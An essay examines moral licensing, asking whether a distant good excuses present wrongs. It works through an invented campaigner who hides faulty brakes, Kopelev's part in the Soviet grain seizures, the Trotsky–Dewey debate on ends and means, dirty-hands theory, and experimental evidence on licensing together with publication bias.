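# Moral Licensing in Large Movements: Whether a Distant Future Good Excuses Present Wrongs

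## What the argument claims and the terms needed to judge it

Moral licensing is behaving worse after, or because of, something good one has done or plans to do. Social psychologists have studied it since about 2001, mostly in small matters such as gifts to charity or cheating on a test. Similar thinking appears on a much larger scale in politics, charity and activism, where people working for a just society, a stable climate or the survival of humanity sometimes treat their contribution to that future as credit that excuses harm they do today. This raises the question of whether such credit can excuse a harm. Moral philosophers have long asked a related question, whether a good end can make a bad means right. People who defend themselves by pointing to a cause often answer one of these questions when asked the other.

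In an invented case, Marta runs a small campaign for a clean-air law that should prevent many deaths from lung disease over the next fifty years if parliament passes it. Eight volunteers tour the country in the campaign's old minibus. Three weeks before the vote, a mechanic tells Marta that the brakes are worn and could fail on a long descent. A repair would take a week out of the tour, and she has no money to hire another bus. She doesn't tell the volunteers, and the tour goes on.

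If a friend found out and challenged her, Marta might reason as follows:

1. The goal is very good, because the law will save many lives.
2. My work contributes to that goal.
3. I therefore have moral credit.
4. The credit outweighs or excuses the harm I am doing now.

Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. The law may save few additional people, perhaps because the dirtiest cars and boilers are being replaced anyway. Or the law may be very valuable but Marta may contribute nothing to it, because parliament would have passed it without the tour or rejects it despite the tour. Her contribution could even be negative, since a crash with eight volunteers aboard, followed by the news that she knew about the brakes, would probably cause the bill to fail.

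Even if the law passes and the tour helped, Marta's share of the credit is hard to determine, because the volunteers, the doctors who counted the deaths, the donors and the members of parliament who voted yes also helped. It is also unclear whether helping earns her any credit that could excuse a wrong. If she had a duty to do this work, or drew a salary for it, she may only have done what she owed.

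Suppose, finally, that her credit is real and large. Nobody thinks that saving four hundred patients entitles a surgeon to be careless with the next one. Most of the volunteers in the bus are not the people whose lungs the law will protect, so its benefits to others do not compensate them.

The step from credit to harm can also mean two different things. Marta may mean that she had to hide the fault to win the vote. That is an argument about means and ends, and it would be no stronger or weaker if she had joined the campaign yesterday. Or she may mean that ten years of service entitle her to a lapse. If she took money from the petty cash for a holiday, only this second argument could excuse her, because the theft does nothing for clean air.

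### Justification, excuse and license

"It was all right" can mean that the act was right, that it was wrong but Marta is not to blame, or only that she felt free to do it. J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956) gives the classic account of how the first two differ. Someone who justifies an act admits doing it and argues that it was good, sensible or at least permissible. Someone who offers an excuse concedes that the act was bad but denies full responsibility. In Austin's example, a person who dropped a tea tray may justify it by saying that "an emotional storm was about to break out" or excuse it by saying that "there was a wasp." Similarly, someone may justify a killing by saying that it happened in battle, or excuse it by saying that it was an accident, if a reckless one.

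A distant good can easily serve as a justification, for example that the vote mattered more than the risk, but it makes a poor excuse. Excuses usually point to something that interfered with a person's knowledge or control, as the wasp did. Marta's hopes for the law were her reason for keeping quiet, and they interfered with neither. If she had gone three nights without sleep and misread the mechanic's note, that would be an excuse, but it would work equally well for someone selling carpets because it doesn't depend on the cause. A good cause may still reduce blame, since most people think better of someone who lies for clean air than of someone who lies for a bonus. But that doesn't clear the person entirely, and as Austin remarked, "few excuses get us out of it completely".

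Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line between justification and excuse. Baron, in *Justifications and excuses*, asks whether a person who acts on a reasonable but mistaken belief has a justification or only an excuse. The question matters for people with distant goals, who nearly always act on forecasts that they cannot check. Bruno, in *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing*, uses "the classical understanding" for the view that a full excuse means wrongdoing without fault. Bruno doubts that the usual examples fit this view, arguing that ignorance, duress and compulsion can bear on whether the act was permissible. Whoever is right, the distinction affects what Marta should do now. If her silence was justified, she should do the same next time, but if it was only excusable, she should speak up next time and owes the volunteers an apology.

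A psychological license is a fact about Marta's state of mind, so it does not settle whether her act is permissible. *Moral Self-Licensing* (Merritt, Effron and Monin, 2010) describes people whose past good conduct makes them more willing to do something morally doubtful, because they worry less about feeling or appearing immoral. A person may feel licensed to do something indefensible, or something that was permissible all along.

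### Credits, credentials and plans

Psychologists have two explanations of how a good deed could free someone in this way. The first compares morality to a bank account. Good deeds build up *moral credits*, which a person can use to offset a deed he still sees as bad. For example, a charity worker might knowingly pad an expense claim and tell himself that he has worked enough unpaid weekends to make up for it.

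*Moral credentials* change how the later act looks. Merritt and colleagues give the example of an employer who fires a Black employee. The reason could be racism or the employee's poor work. An employer who feels he has already shown that he is not racist can rule out racism as his motive and fire the employee with confidence. He does not think he is using up moral credit, because he does not think he is doing anything wrong.

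Merritt and colleagues draw different predictions from the two explanations. Someone who relies on credits will judge the act as harshly as anyone else would, feel worse about himself afterwards, and stop when his credits run low. Someone who relies on credentials will judge the act more kindly and can repeat it indefinitely, so long as each new act is ambiguous enough to seem innocent. Marta might think that she is wronging the volunteers but has earned the right to. Or she might think that a person who has given ten years to public health would obviously never endanger anyone, so the mechanic must be fussing. The second thought is probably more dangerous in someone responsible for a bus, because it removes the reason to get the brakes checked again.

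The upper limit on credits also depends on a person having an ordinary number of them. Someone who has given blood twice has few credits to draw on, but someone who believes she is helping to save thousands of lives, or all future lives, may never notice hers decreasing.

Marta's law has not passed yet, so she is using credit for something that has not happened. Prospective licensing is moral licensing by a good deed that is planned or expected. *Prospective moral licensing* (Cascio and Plant, 2015) reports four studies of it. In one, which Pacific Standard's *Planning to Do Good Tomorrow Gives Us Permission to Be Bad Today* recounts, the researchers asked students whether they would give blood at a drive in the next few weeks. Those who said yes then expressed more prejudice on a questionnaire about Black people than students who had not been asked. Cascio and Plant attributed this to credits,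 because the bias extended to openly prejudiced answers, and credentials help only when an act can be read as innocent. Psychologists dispute how large and how reliable licensing effects are, but the study illustrates prospective licensing because the students had not yet given blood.

### Counting results and respecting limits

Whether Marta was in fact justified depends on what makes acts right. Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong only by how good their results are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the law would save 1,000 lives and that the tour raises its chance of passing by one percentage point. The tour would then save ten lives on average. If there is one chance in 200 that the brakes fail and kill all eight volunteers, the expected loss is 0.04 lives. If a crash would also destroy the bill, which otherwise has an even chance of passing, the expected loss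 rises to about 2.5 lives, nearly all of it from the damage to the bill. That is still less than the expected gain of ten lives, so a consequentialist would favor driving on over canceling the tour.

Telling the volunteers might be better still, if nearly all of them would go anyway. If half of them refused and the tour lost half its effect, silence would have the better result on these figures. A careful consequentialist would reply that the figures are inadequate, because they come from someone who wants the tour to go on and leave out the effect on a movement when its members learn that their leaders hide things from them. Many consequentialists would have Marta follow a firm rule of honesty for these reasons. Even so, their objection to hiding the fault is about results, so better results could in principle overcome it.

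A consequentialist judges Marta's act by comparing its consequences with those of the other acts open to her. Her ten years of service don't affect the comparison, because they are the same whichever act she chooses. So under the strictest form of the view that good ends can justify harmful means, past good deeds do not help justify a harmful act. A consequentialist must take seriously the argument that "the cause requires it", but need not take seriously a defense that begins "after all I have done for the cause".

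The main rival view holds that some things are wrong to do to people even when doing them would produce more good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates it with a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. If only the number of lives mattered, the surgeon should operate, but almost everyone recoils at the idea. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick called such limits side constraints. They restrict what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of having fewer people break them.

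Nozick argued for this using the example of a visit to the dentist. People sensibly accept pain in the dentist's chair to avoid worse pain later, because they get the benefit themselves. This does not justify a society in imposing costs on some of its members for a larger benefit to others, because a society consists of separate people, each with one life. There is no larger being that suffers in one of its parts and gains in another. Hence, in Nozick's words, "no moral balancing act can take place among us". Nozick also wrote that you are using a person as a means if he would not have dealt with you had he known what you were using him for, even if he gets something out of it. That comes close to describing Marta's volunteers, although Nozick left the ethics of concealment aside as a matter for moral rather than political philosophy.

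The dentist argument is weaker than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* points out that a utilitarian (a consequentialist who counts welfare) need not believe in any larger being. She can say that it is rational to keep total burdens down, whoever bears them, and that a visit to the dentist is the case where only one person is involved. Nozick needs the further claim that burdens and benefits balance only within a single life, which is more or less the point in dispute.

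Side constraints are harder to defend when the stakes are very high. If one lie would prevent a million deaths, refusing to lie starts to look like following a rule for its own sake. Some philosophers therefore hold that constraints bind up to a threshold of disaster and give way beyond it. They then have to say where the threshold lies, and why it should be a thousand lives rather than nine hundred. Nozick largely declined to address the issue. This is a serious gap for anyone judging movements with vast aims, because such movements can always cite a number large enough to exceed any threshold.

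### What is different about large movements

A shopkeeper who tells herself that a year of honesty entitles her to one dishonest afternoon can at least check whether she was honest that year. A member of a movement with a distant goal often cannot check whether the good that supposedly excuses a wrong will happen. Marta may be dead before anyone can count the lives that the law saved, and a revolutionary or a campaigner against human extinction may be working for people born centuries from now. Someone who promises to give blood next month can be checked on next month. A person who relies on a result in the far future never faces such a check, so nobody discovers if the good she counted on fails to happen, and she has no occasion to correct her estimate.

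Schroeder, Caruso and Epley found in *Many hands make overlooked work* that when members of a group each state their own share of the work, the shares add up to more than 100 percent, and the excess grows with the size of the group. Schroeder (2017) reports in *Who's Really Doing the Work?* that in study groups of eight or more business students, the claims totaled over 140 percent on average. Because those students were already in their groups, the researchers also randomly assigned 339 museum visitors to teams of three or six and had them squeeze a handgrip as often as they could in a minute. The claims totaled 104 percent in teams of three and nearly 114 percent in teams of six.

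Pride probably doesn't explain much of the excess, since few people take much pride in squeezing a handgrip. The researchers attribute it mainly to attention, because people remember what they did themselves and overlook the rest. Members claimed less when they had to think about the others first. A movement is far larger than a team of six, and we can only guess how much the excess would grow there. Still, a larger excess would make it harder for a member to use only her fair share of the credit, even if she meant to.

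Marta herself estimates the value of the law, her part in it and the danger from the brakes. The volunteers would have had good reason to dispute her figures, but she has made sure they can't. According to *When Virtue Leads to Villainy* (Effron and Conway, 2015), people who need a license can create one, for instance by planning to act more virtuously or by exaggerating how bad their forgone misdeeds were. An estimate of lives saved in fifty years leaves at least as much room for invention.

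Research on charities suggests that this happens in practice. De Bruin Cardoso, Russell and colleagues (2024), in *How moral goodness drives unethical behaviour in NGOs*, interviewed 34 staff members and volunteers of nongovernmental organizations and collected 151 cases of misconduct. They attributed 22 percent of the cases to people justifying unethical means by the organization's mission. These cases typically involved false reports, usually to donors, but the same reasoning also led people to cover up misconduct or leave it without proper follow-up. Nearly half of the 151 cases involved something closer to credentials, a belief that people in such organizations are simply good, which left codes of conduct unwritten or unenforced. The sample is small, and the researchers sorted the cases into categories they had proposed beforehand, so the percentages deserve little weight. The kinds of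 offense are more informative, because false reports and cover-ups deceive the people who might have checked the accounts.

A later study by De Bruin Cardoso, Meyer and Kaptein (2025), *How the 'NGO Halo' Increases Risk of Unethical Practices*, measured how much people idealize their organization's mission, morals and staff, and found more unethical behavior where they idealize them more. This is a correlation, so glorifying the mission may lead people to behave badly, or people who have behaved badly may use the mission afterwards to justify what they did.

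### Costs that nearly everyone accepts

None of this makes it wrong to burden people now for a later good. Governments tax people to build flood defenses against a storm that may not come for a hundred years, after many of the taxpayers have died. Volunteers in medical trials take drugs that may harm them so that later patients can have a safe treatment. If a distant or uncertain benefit were enough to make an act wrong, both practices would be wrong.

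Consent explains why the trial is acceptable. A boxer who agrees to a match gives up the right not to be hit by the other boxer, and a patient who knows the risks of a drug can agree to take them. Consent does not explain the tax, since the taxpayer who voted against the sea wall pays as well. On Nozick's view, such a compulsory tax is suspect for this reason. Most people accept it anyway, presumably because the cost is public and modest, falls on everyone under the same rules, and comes from a government that voters can remove. Marta's volunteers had neither given consent nor had these public safeguards. She could have told them about the brakes and let each decide whether to get on the bus, and those who did would have been in much the same position as the patients in the trial. It is difficult to say which present burdens are unacceptable, particularly where asking is impossible or the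 people who would have to agree might well refuse.

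## Soviet grain requisitions and the Trotsky–Dewey exchange on ends and means

The Soviet state took grain from Ukrainian peasants for the sake of communism without asking their consent, and by late 1932 many peasants were hiding it. Lev Kopelev, a twenty-year-old from the city, helped search for it. He was a keen member of the Communist youth league and worked for the newspaper of a locomotive factory in Kharkov. He later spent nearly ten years in Soviet prisons and camps, became a scholar of German literature and a dissident, and wrote memoirs in which he tried to understand how he could have taken part.

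### Kopelev in the villages

By 1932 the state had forced most Ukrainian peasants into collective farms and was taking a large part of each harvest, mainly to feed the cities. Kopelev's *Education of a True Believer* (1980) reconstructs the campaign from old newspapers. Officials collected about 7.6 million tonnes of grain in Ukraine in 1930 and 7.1 million in 1931. They planned to take 5.8 million in 1932, but by the start of October they had collected only a quarter of that. Stalin had already written a law that allowed courts to impose the death penalty for stealing grain from a collective farm. In December the government blacklisted villages that had fallen short, stopped all trade with them and emptied their shops.

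Brigades of activists searched house by house. History News Network's *Once More in Ukraine, Dehumanization Precursor to Mass Murder* reprints part of an article in which the historian Anne Applebaum describes them breaking open walls and pushing rods up chimneys. They also watched for smoke, because it could mean that a family had flour and was baking bread. Applebaum estimates that about 4 million people starved to death.

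Kopelev gave his own account in *No Jail for Thought* (1977), in a passage that the blog post *When Mortals Say ‘Ends Justify Means’, Do Devils Smile* (2020) reproduces. He probed the ground with an iron rod for loose spots where a family might have buried grain. He emptied old people's storage chests and stopped his ears to the children's crying. In the spring he saw women and children with swollen bellies and corpses lying in the huts, and he helped persuade people who could barely walk to sow the next crop.

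He wrote that he and his generation firmly believed the ends justified the means, and that for the triumph of communism "everything was permissible", including the destruction of millions of people. He thought the peasants would be better off in the end. He blamed their suffering on their own ignorance or the schemes of class enemies, and was sure he knew better than they did what to sow and when to plow. According to the preface to the Russian edition of his memoir, *И сотворил себе кумира* (2010) ("And I Made Myself an Idol"), he was proud at the time of helping to take the grain and ashamed only of his pity for the people he was robbing.

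Little of this is moral licensing in the psychologists' sense. Kopelev believed that the goal, rather than his years of service, gave him the right to rob people, and he would have reasoned the same way on his first day in the youth league. Moral credentials probably played some part, since he recalled that people like him saw themselves as "virtuous and honorable militants" even while they lied and killed.

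People who were confident that communism was worth the deaths should usually have been able to look at those deaths and count them. Kopelev instead quieted himself with stock phrases such as "we went too far" and "the logic of the class struggle". Viktor Kravchenko, who served in a similar brigade and later defected, wrote of "half-closing your eyes—and your mind", in a passage quoted by Applebaum. Both men wrote long after they had rejected communism, so they may have remembered more doubt than they felt. But Kopelev also said that what he feared most in those years was losing his faith, which suggests that he sensed how easily he could lose it.

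Newspapers helped Kopelev keep believing in the campaign. He found a farm journal of the time which claimed that peasants with grain were starving themselves and their families to stir up discontent, which made a child swollen from hunger evidence of sabotage. When one village starved and another ten kilometers away got by, people concluded that the officials in the starving village had been too soft. When the party dismissed the Kharkov secretary who had ordered some of the harshest seizures, Kopelev and his friends took this as proof that it corrected its mistakes. He followed the production figures closely and was elated when the Stalingrad factory reached 120 tractors a day. The death figures, which would have counted against the campaign, were still a state secret when he was writing.

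Kopelev came to believe that Stalin had his own purpose in the grain campaign. He thought Stalin feared that the new farms, run by loyal local communists, might become independent peasant unions, and wanted to break them. Historians disagree about Stalin's motives. But if Kopelev was right, he had been mistaken about which goal he was serving, and the value of communism could not have justified what he did, because he was not helping to bring it about.

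### Trotsky's defense of revolutionary means

Leon Trotsky helped lead the 1917 revolution, then lost to Stalin, who drove him into exile. In the Moscow show trials of the 1930s, prosecutors accused him of plotting against the Soviet state. A commission under the American philosopher John Dewey held hearings at Trotsky's house in Mexico in 1937 and cleared him. Many Western critics nevertheless concluded that Stalin and Trotsky shared the immoral principle that the end justifies the means, and that the only difference between them was that Stalin had won. Trotsky replied in *Their Morals and Ours*, which appeared in June 1938 in The New International, a Marxist monthly in New York.

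Trotsky began by accepting much of the principle that ends justify means. He wrote that shooting is neither good nor bad in itself. Shooting a mad dog that threatens a child is a virtue, while shooting to murder is a crime. If ends do not justify means, the standard for judging means must come from outside human society and its purposes. Trotsky thought that this leads back to God, even when philosophers call it conscience or a moral sense. He added that British utilitarians agreed with him without noticing it, because they judged acts by their contribution to general happiness.

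This part of his argument is weak. Nozick's case for side constraints, which starts from the separateness of people's lives, may be mistaken, but it does not depend on God.

Trotsky then pointed out that the principle settles very little, because the end must also be justified. A machine is an end while workers are building it and becomes a means once it is installed in the factory. Something must therefore justify the whole series of means and ends, and for Trotsky it was increasing human power over nature and abolishing the power of some people over others. Few people would object to this goal, or at least to its second half.

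Trotsky then argued that a means is permissible only if it *really* leads to the liberation of mankind. By this test, revolutionaries may not set one group of workers against another, replace the workers' trust in themselves with worship of leaders, or try to "make the masses happy without their participation". He called deceiving the masses and staging false trials the greatest of crimes, and said they could only prolong the rule of a clique, whatever purpose the clique claimed.

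By this standard the grain seizures were plainly wrong, since Kopelev was trying to make peasants happy without their participation and was certain that he knew better than they did. Trotsky might have answered that his rule protected the working class, and that peasants with grain to hide were not part of it. Kopelev recalled that Trotsky's own faction had wanted to put more pressure on the kulaks, the party's name for supposedly rich peasants. A rule that protects only one class gives people little protection when the party decides who belongs to that class.

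By his own test, Trotsky had no moral objection to assassinating an oppressor, but he opposed it as a method because experience showed that lone assassins cannot replace a mass movement. He thought blowing up General Franco and his staff would be entirely sensible in a civil war. He could no more imagine war without lies than a machine without oil. He still took full responsibility for his 1919 decree to take hostage the relatives of Red Army commanders who defected to the enemy. He argued that a slave who uses violence to break his chains is not the moral equal of the owner who used violence to put them on.

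### Dewey's reply

Dewey's reply, *Means and Ends* (1938), came out in the same magazine in August. He rejected eternal moral truths as firmly as Trotsky did and agreed that only consequences can justify a means. He asked whether Trotsky had kept to these premises.

Dewey separated two meanings of "end": the results an action actually has, and the result someone has in mind while acting, which he called the end-in-view. A builder's idea of a house is an end-in-view that guides the work, but it is not the house that gets built. According to Dewey, "the end justifies the means" has a bad name because people justify their actions by the end-in-view. They sincerely intend a good result, and their sincerity seems to excuse them from finding out what their methods are producing.

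Dewey argued that Trotsky's statement that a means must really lead to liberation should have committed him to examining every possible method, without favoring any in advance, and comparing their probable results. But Trotsky wrote that revolutionary morality "deduces a rule for conduct from the laws of the development of society", above all from the class struggle, which he called the law of all laws. He therefore fixed the method before looking at any results. Dewey compared this to a doctor who deduces the only road to health from a law of biology and sees no need to examine anything further.

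Dewey added that the law would not help even if it were true, because history could move by class struggle without leading to freedom. Class struggle can also take many forms, from strikes to mass executions, and only a comparison of their effects could show which ones serve the goal. Dewey did not rule out class struggle as a method, but he said that someone had to show that it worked. He suggested that the Soviet revolution might have taken the course it did because its leaders deduced their methods instead of testing them.

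Trotsky never answered Dewey. Novack (1965), an American Marxist who sided with Trotsky, wrote that Trotsky had wanted to reply but that other work prevented it. One of Stalin's agents murdered Trotsky in 1940.

Some of Dewey's criticism is too harsh. Trotsky did consider results when he rejected assassination, citing experience as well as theory, and he wrote that the experience of the movement must settle particular cases. A later critic of the pamphlet, writing in New Politics, is unconvinced that Trotsky approved of the maxim about ends and means. He did approve of it, but with a condition that most people who appeal to it leave out.

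The hostage decree is a better test of whether Trotsky kept to the condition, but Dewey, who confined himself mostly to the end of the essay, did not discuss it. Trotsky said that the decree had led to hardly a single execution, and that hundreds of thousands of people would have lived if the revolution had been less generous from the start. He offered no evidence for the second claim, though it needed some. He then said that the decree's justification lay only in the historical content of the struggle, meaning who was fighting whom. Dewey's complaint applies here, because the actual effects of taking hostages no longer matter to the argument. Victor Serge, who had joined the Bolsheviks in 1919 and knew Trotsky well, wrote a manuscript on *Their Morals and Ours* in 1940. According to his translator, he admitted in it that the germs of Stalinism were already present in the movement's heroic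 early period.

Dewey has the stronger argument, and the grain campaign shows why his demand was practical. Trotsky wrote that one must sow seeds of wheat to get an ear of wheat. In January 1933, Kopelev recalled, the Kharkov party secretary had the seed grain confiscated in a village called Popovka. By late February the government was allotting Ukraine some 330,000 tonnes of seed for farms that had none left to sow. Anyone who had asked what the seizures were doing to the next harvest could have found out within weeks, without waiting for the liberation of mankind. The activists did not ask because they were already certain that collective farming would bring plenty.

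Dewey's test has two weaknesses. It is most reliable for results that arrive soon, and a movement with a remote goal can always say that the good results are still to come. Dewey also asked only that people judge consequences as well as they can, and a sincere activist in 1932 might have believed he was doing so.

The other, more serious weakness is that Dewey's essay gives no reason to spare Popovka if a fair inquiry had shown that starving it really would help to free mankind. He could reply that the deaths are also consequences, and that four million of them are a large part of the method's result. Counting them makes the method much harder to justify, but a large enough benefit would still justify it. Neither Dewey nor Trotsky asked whether the people in Popovka had a claim not to die for somebody else's future.

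### Remote goals: Herzen and Berlin

Alexander Herzen, a Russian socialist who left for Paris in 1847, had raised a different objection ninety years earlier in *From the Other Shore*, which he wrote after watching the revolutions of 1848 fail. In one of its dialogues, a speaker says that an infinitely remote goal is no goal at all. A goal must be closer, and should at least be "the laborer's daily wage, or pleasure in the work performed". The speaker compares progress to a god who demands sacrifices and retreats as people toil toward him.

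An "infinitely remote" goal, in the sense meant here, keeps receding, because every generation has to make sacrifices for the next and none ever enjoys the result. A sea wall that will be finished in thirty years is also a distant goal, but it gets nearer every year, and people can check how high it is. Communism as Kopelev knew it was in danger of becoming infinitely remote, because there was no date for the happiness that was supposed to make up for the hunger, even though there were dates for the tractor plants and harvest quotas.

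The philosopher Isaiah Berlin made Herzen's remark famous and built a broader argument on it. In an essay on Herzen in The New York Review of Books, Berlin wrote that revolutionaries defend the slaughter of thousands today by promising that millions will be happy in an invisible future, though the suffering is certain and the happiness may never come. Berlin has Herzen say that because nobody can predict the future accurately, excusing brutality with such promises is "either lunacy or fraud".

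Uncertainty alone does not establish this much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an uprising would certainly kill 1,000 people and had a one in a hundred chance of preventing ten million deaths. It would save 100,000 lives on average, so someone who judged acts only by their expected results would go ahead. Berlin's argument is stronger if nobody has any basis for estimating that chance. A revolutionary who can't estimate the chance that an uprising will free people usually can't estimate the chance that it will produce a worse tyranny either. The worse tyranny may well be more likely, and he can be confident only that people will die.

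The speaker in the same dialogue also asks whether we want to condemn everyone alive today to be "caryatids supporting a floor for others some day to dance on". (Caryatids are the stone women who hold up the roofs of some Greek temples.) This would be a good objection even if the future benefit were certain, because it concerns what a movement may do to people living now. It is close to Nozick's complaint about using one person for another's benefit, though Herzen distrusted eternal moral rules and would not have presented it as one.

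Herzen may not have held the view for which Berlin praised him. *The Invisible Future* (2025), an essay on a personal blog, compares Berlin's portrait with *From the Other Shore* and finds little resemblance. The line about caryatids comes from an unnamed speaker in a dialogue, so it may not be Herzen's opinion. The same speaker then predicts a revolution in which the innocent and the guilty will die together, as they did at Pompeii, and he seems to win the argument. Much of Herzen's book attacks moderate republicans, not the far left, because they shot workers in June 1848. Elsewhere Herzen compares the socialists to Columbus, who would never have set sail if he had insisted on knowing where he was going.

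The blogger has read one book by a man whose writings fill thirty volumes, and concedes that its later essays sound more like Berlin's Herzen. Foretelling a catastrophe is also different from recommending one. The Columbus passage is harder to explain away, because there Herzen seems to recommend giving up what people have for a destination he admits he cannot describe. Berlin probably made Herzen seem more consistent, and more like Berlin himself, than he was. The argument doesn't depend on Herzen having made it, and the blogger agrees with it while rejecting the attribution.

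### Dirty hands

Trotsky and Dewey both assumed that if the end justifies a terrible act, the person who did it has nothing left to answer for. But according to the idea of dirty hands, someone may do what had to be done and still be guilty of a wrong.

Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins* (1949) is based on a real killing in Moscow in 1905. A young revolutionary, Kaliayev, waits with a bomb for the carriage of the Grand Duke Sergei, the tsar's uncle. When it comes, he sees two children inside and does not throw the bomb. His comrade Stepan is furious and says that because Kaliayev spared these two, thousands of Russian children will go on dying of hunger for years. Kaliayev answers that he loves the people alive now and will not strike them for the sake of a distant city he cannot be sure of.

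Two days later the Grand Duke is alone, and Kaliayev kills him. The chief of police offers to spare Kaliayev if he repents and betrays the others. Kaliayev refuses and goes to the gallows almost gladly, because he thinks that a man who takes a life for justice must give up his own, and that accepting a pardon would make him only a murderer.

Unlike the young Kopelev, Kaliayev keeps a limit that the cause cannot override, and he never tells himself that the killing is clean. It is harder to accept that his own death makes up for it. His execution does not bring back the husband of the Grand Duke's widow, who visits him in prison, and a movement whose members were all willing to die could justify killing a great many people by the same reasoning.

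Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, took up the play in his paper *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973). His main example is a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war. The politician's police capture a rebel leader who probably knows the location of bombs hidden in apartment buildings around the city and set to go off within a day. The politician believes torture is always wrong, but he orders it to save the people in the buildings. Walzer thought the politician might be right to give the order but was still guilty of a moral wrong, and that we should want leaders who know both things. A leader who refused to act would fail the people who depended on him, and one who felt nothing afterwards would be dangerous.

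Walzer admired Camus's assassins, who accepted execution for their killings, but noticed that politicians face no such punishment. A protester who breaks the law for moral reasons can show that he means it by accepting the court's punishment, while a leader who breaks a moral rule for reasons of state usually keeps his job. Walzer wanted a way to honor such leaders for the good they had done and punish them for the wrong, but admitted he did not know who could do it.

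Many philosophers find the idea incoherent. Calling an act right, all things considered, means that the person should do it, and calling it wrong means that he should not. If the politician should order the torture, he does no wrong by ordering it. He may feel sick about it, as a surgeon might after amputating a child's leg, but he is no more guilty than the surgeon. Some utilitarians add that guilt is still useful in leaders because it discourages them from breaking good rules too easily.

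Walzer replied that a moral rule does not disappear when something outweighs it. Using Austin's distinction between justification and excuse, he argued that the politician's defense is not quite either one. The politician had good reasons and was in full control of himself, but he still did something terrible to a man, and he knows it. Walzer also thought that the utilitarians had no good way to preserve the guilt they found useful in leaders. If they persuaded leaders that the guilt was groundless, leaders would stop feeling it, and if they hid that view, they would be praising leaders for a mistake.

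His reply shows that we think such acts leave a moral stain, but not that we are right. In Bernard Williams's example, a truck driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will also feel terrible, though he has done nothing wrong. We can avoid the contradiction more easily if "right" refers to what the politician should do and "wrong" to what he has done to the prisoner. The prisoner can then have a complaint, and perhaps a claim to an apology or compensation, even against someone who chose the best act available. Critics will say this only renames the problem, but it does explain why Marta would owe her volunteers an apology for hiding the worn brakes even if her silence had saved the clean-air law.

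People can know they are doing wrong and still do terrible things. Kopelev wrote that the true believers admitted they sometimes committed villainy, and were convinced that if they had to, "it is for the sake of future good". Someone who feels properly guilty about each wrong may come to treat the guilt as sufficient atonement and go on to the next. Under Walzer's account, a person must still show that the act was necessary. The grain seizures were unnecessary, and they achieved nothing that could offset Kopelev's guilt.

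The army arrested Kopelev in 1945, after he had protested against murders and rapes by Soviet troops in East Prussia. The charges included "bourgeois humanism" and pity for the enemy. He came to regard the years he served as a just punishment for what he had done in the villages twelve years before. Unlike Camus's Kaliayev, he did not think punishment could atone for wrongdoing. He wrote that neither prayer nor anything else could remove this sin, and that he could only live with it as decently as possible, which for him meant not forgetting or hiding it.

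## Experiments on whether good deeds, done or planned, lead to worse conduct

Nobody knows what Kopelev would have done in 1932 without a cause to serve, so his memoirs cannot show whether serving one made him behave worse. For smaller acts, experiments can test whether doing good leads to worse behavior. Researchers randomly assign people to do something good or something neutral, give everyone the same opportunity to behave badly, and compare the groups. Psychologists have published hundreds of papers on moral licensing and related effects. The early experiments mostly found that people behaved worse after doing good. Larger and more careful experiments mostly have not found this effect, although it may still occur when somebody is watching.

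### The hiring experiment

Monin and Miller (2001), in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, asked 132 Princeton students to make two hiring decisions. The students first chose one of five applicants for a starting position at a consulting firm, based on each applicant's photograph, name, college, grades and field of study. The fourth applicant was clearly the best, with an economics degree from a prestigious college and the highest grades. This applicant was a white woman or a Black man for some students and a white man for others. The other four were always white men. More than 83 percent of the students picked the fourth applicant, so many of them had hired a woman or a Black man, though only because that person was the obvious choice.

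After some filler questions, the students considered another job. Some imagined running a small cement company that needed someone to visit building sites and bargain hard with foremen. Others imagined being the chief of an all-white rural police force, where officers told racist jokes and a Black patrolman had quit within a year. They rated whether the job suited a man better than a woman, or a white person better than a Black person. On a scale where 4 meant no preference and 7 meant "much better" for a man or a white person, students whose star applicant had been a woman or a Black man averaged 4.8, compared with 4.4 for the rest.

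Monin and Miller attributed the difference to moral credentials. On this theory, the good deed removes a fear of being or seeming prejudiced that had kept people from saying what they thought, but it doesn't make them more prejudiced. Monin and Miller remarked that people were treating "a molehill's worth of goodwill" as a mountain of virtue. Hiring the star was weak evidence of an open mind, since turning down the best applicant would have been foolish.

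The misconduct was slight too. The students gave an opinion about an imaginary job on a confidential form, and the scenarios included respectable reasons for that opinion. Someone who thinks a Black recruit would be miserable in that police force may be prejudiced or may be worried about the recruit. At most, the students became a little less guarded, which is much less serious than hiding worn brakes.

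In another of Monin and Miller's experiments, students judged five statements about women as right or wrong. One group read crude claims about "most women", such as that most women are not really smart, and another read the same claims about "some women", which are harder to reject. Men who had read the "most women" versions later favored a man for the cement job more strongly than other men did. Women's answers hardly differed between the groups, possibly because the statements had insulted them.

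### Effect sizes and unpublished studies

Experiments use different scales, so researchers convert the results to a common measure before comparing them. The usual measure of effect size is Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals within a group vary:

d = (average of the group that did good − average of the other group) ÷ standard deviation

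Higher scores here mean worse conduct, so a positive d indicates licensing. A negative d means that people who had done good went on to behave better, which psychologists call moral consistency. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports an effect of 0.44 in the hiring experiment. If answers follow a bell curve and we pick one student at random from each group, the student with credentials would give the more biased answer about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if d were zero.

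A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one average. One from 2015 covered 91 studies and found an average effect of 0.31, and one from 2017 covered 106 studies and found 0.32, according to Kuper and Bott (2019) in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* Both averages correspond to about 59 percent on the measure described earlier.

These averages are too high if journals prefer positive results and researchers leave other results unpublished. This publication bias inflates averages most when experiments are small. Xiao and colleagues cite an average of about 130 participants per result in this literature. With 65 people in each group, an effect has to reach about 0.35 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. So even if good deeds had no effect on later conduct, a few experiments would find significant licensing by chance,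 and each would report an effect of about 0.35 or more. If journals published only those experiments, licensing would look well established. Researchers can add to the bias by stopping an experiment once the results favor licensing or by leaving out conditions that did not show it.

*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) found a larger licensing effect in published work than in unpublished work. The average effect size was 0.26 across 88 published results and 0.02 across 67 unpublished ones.

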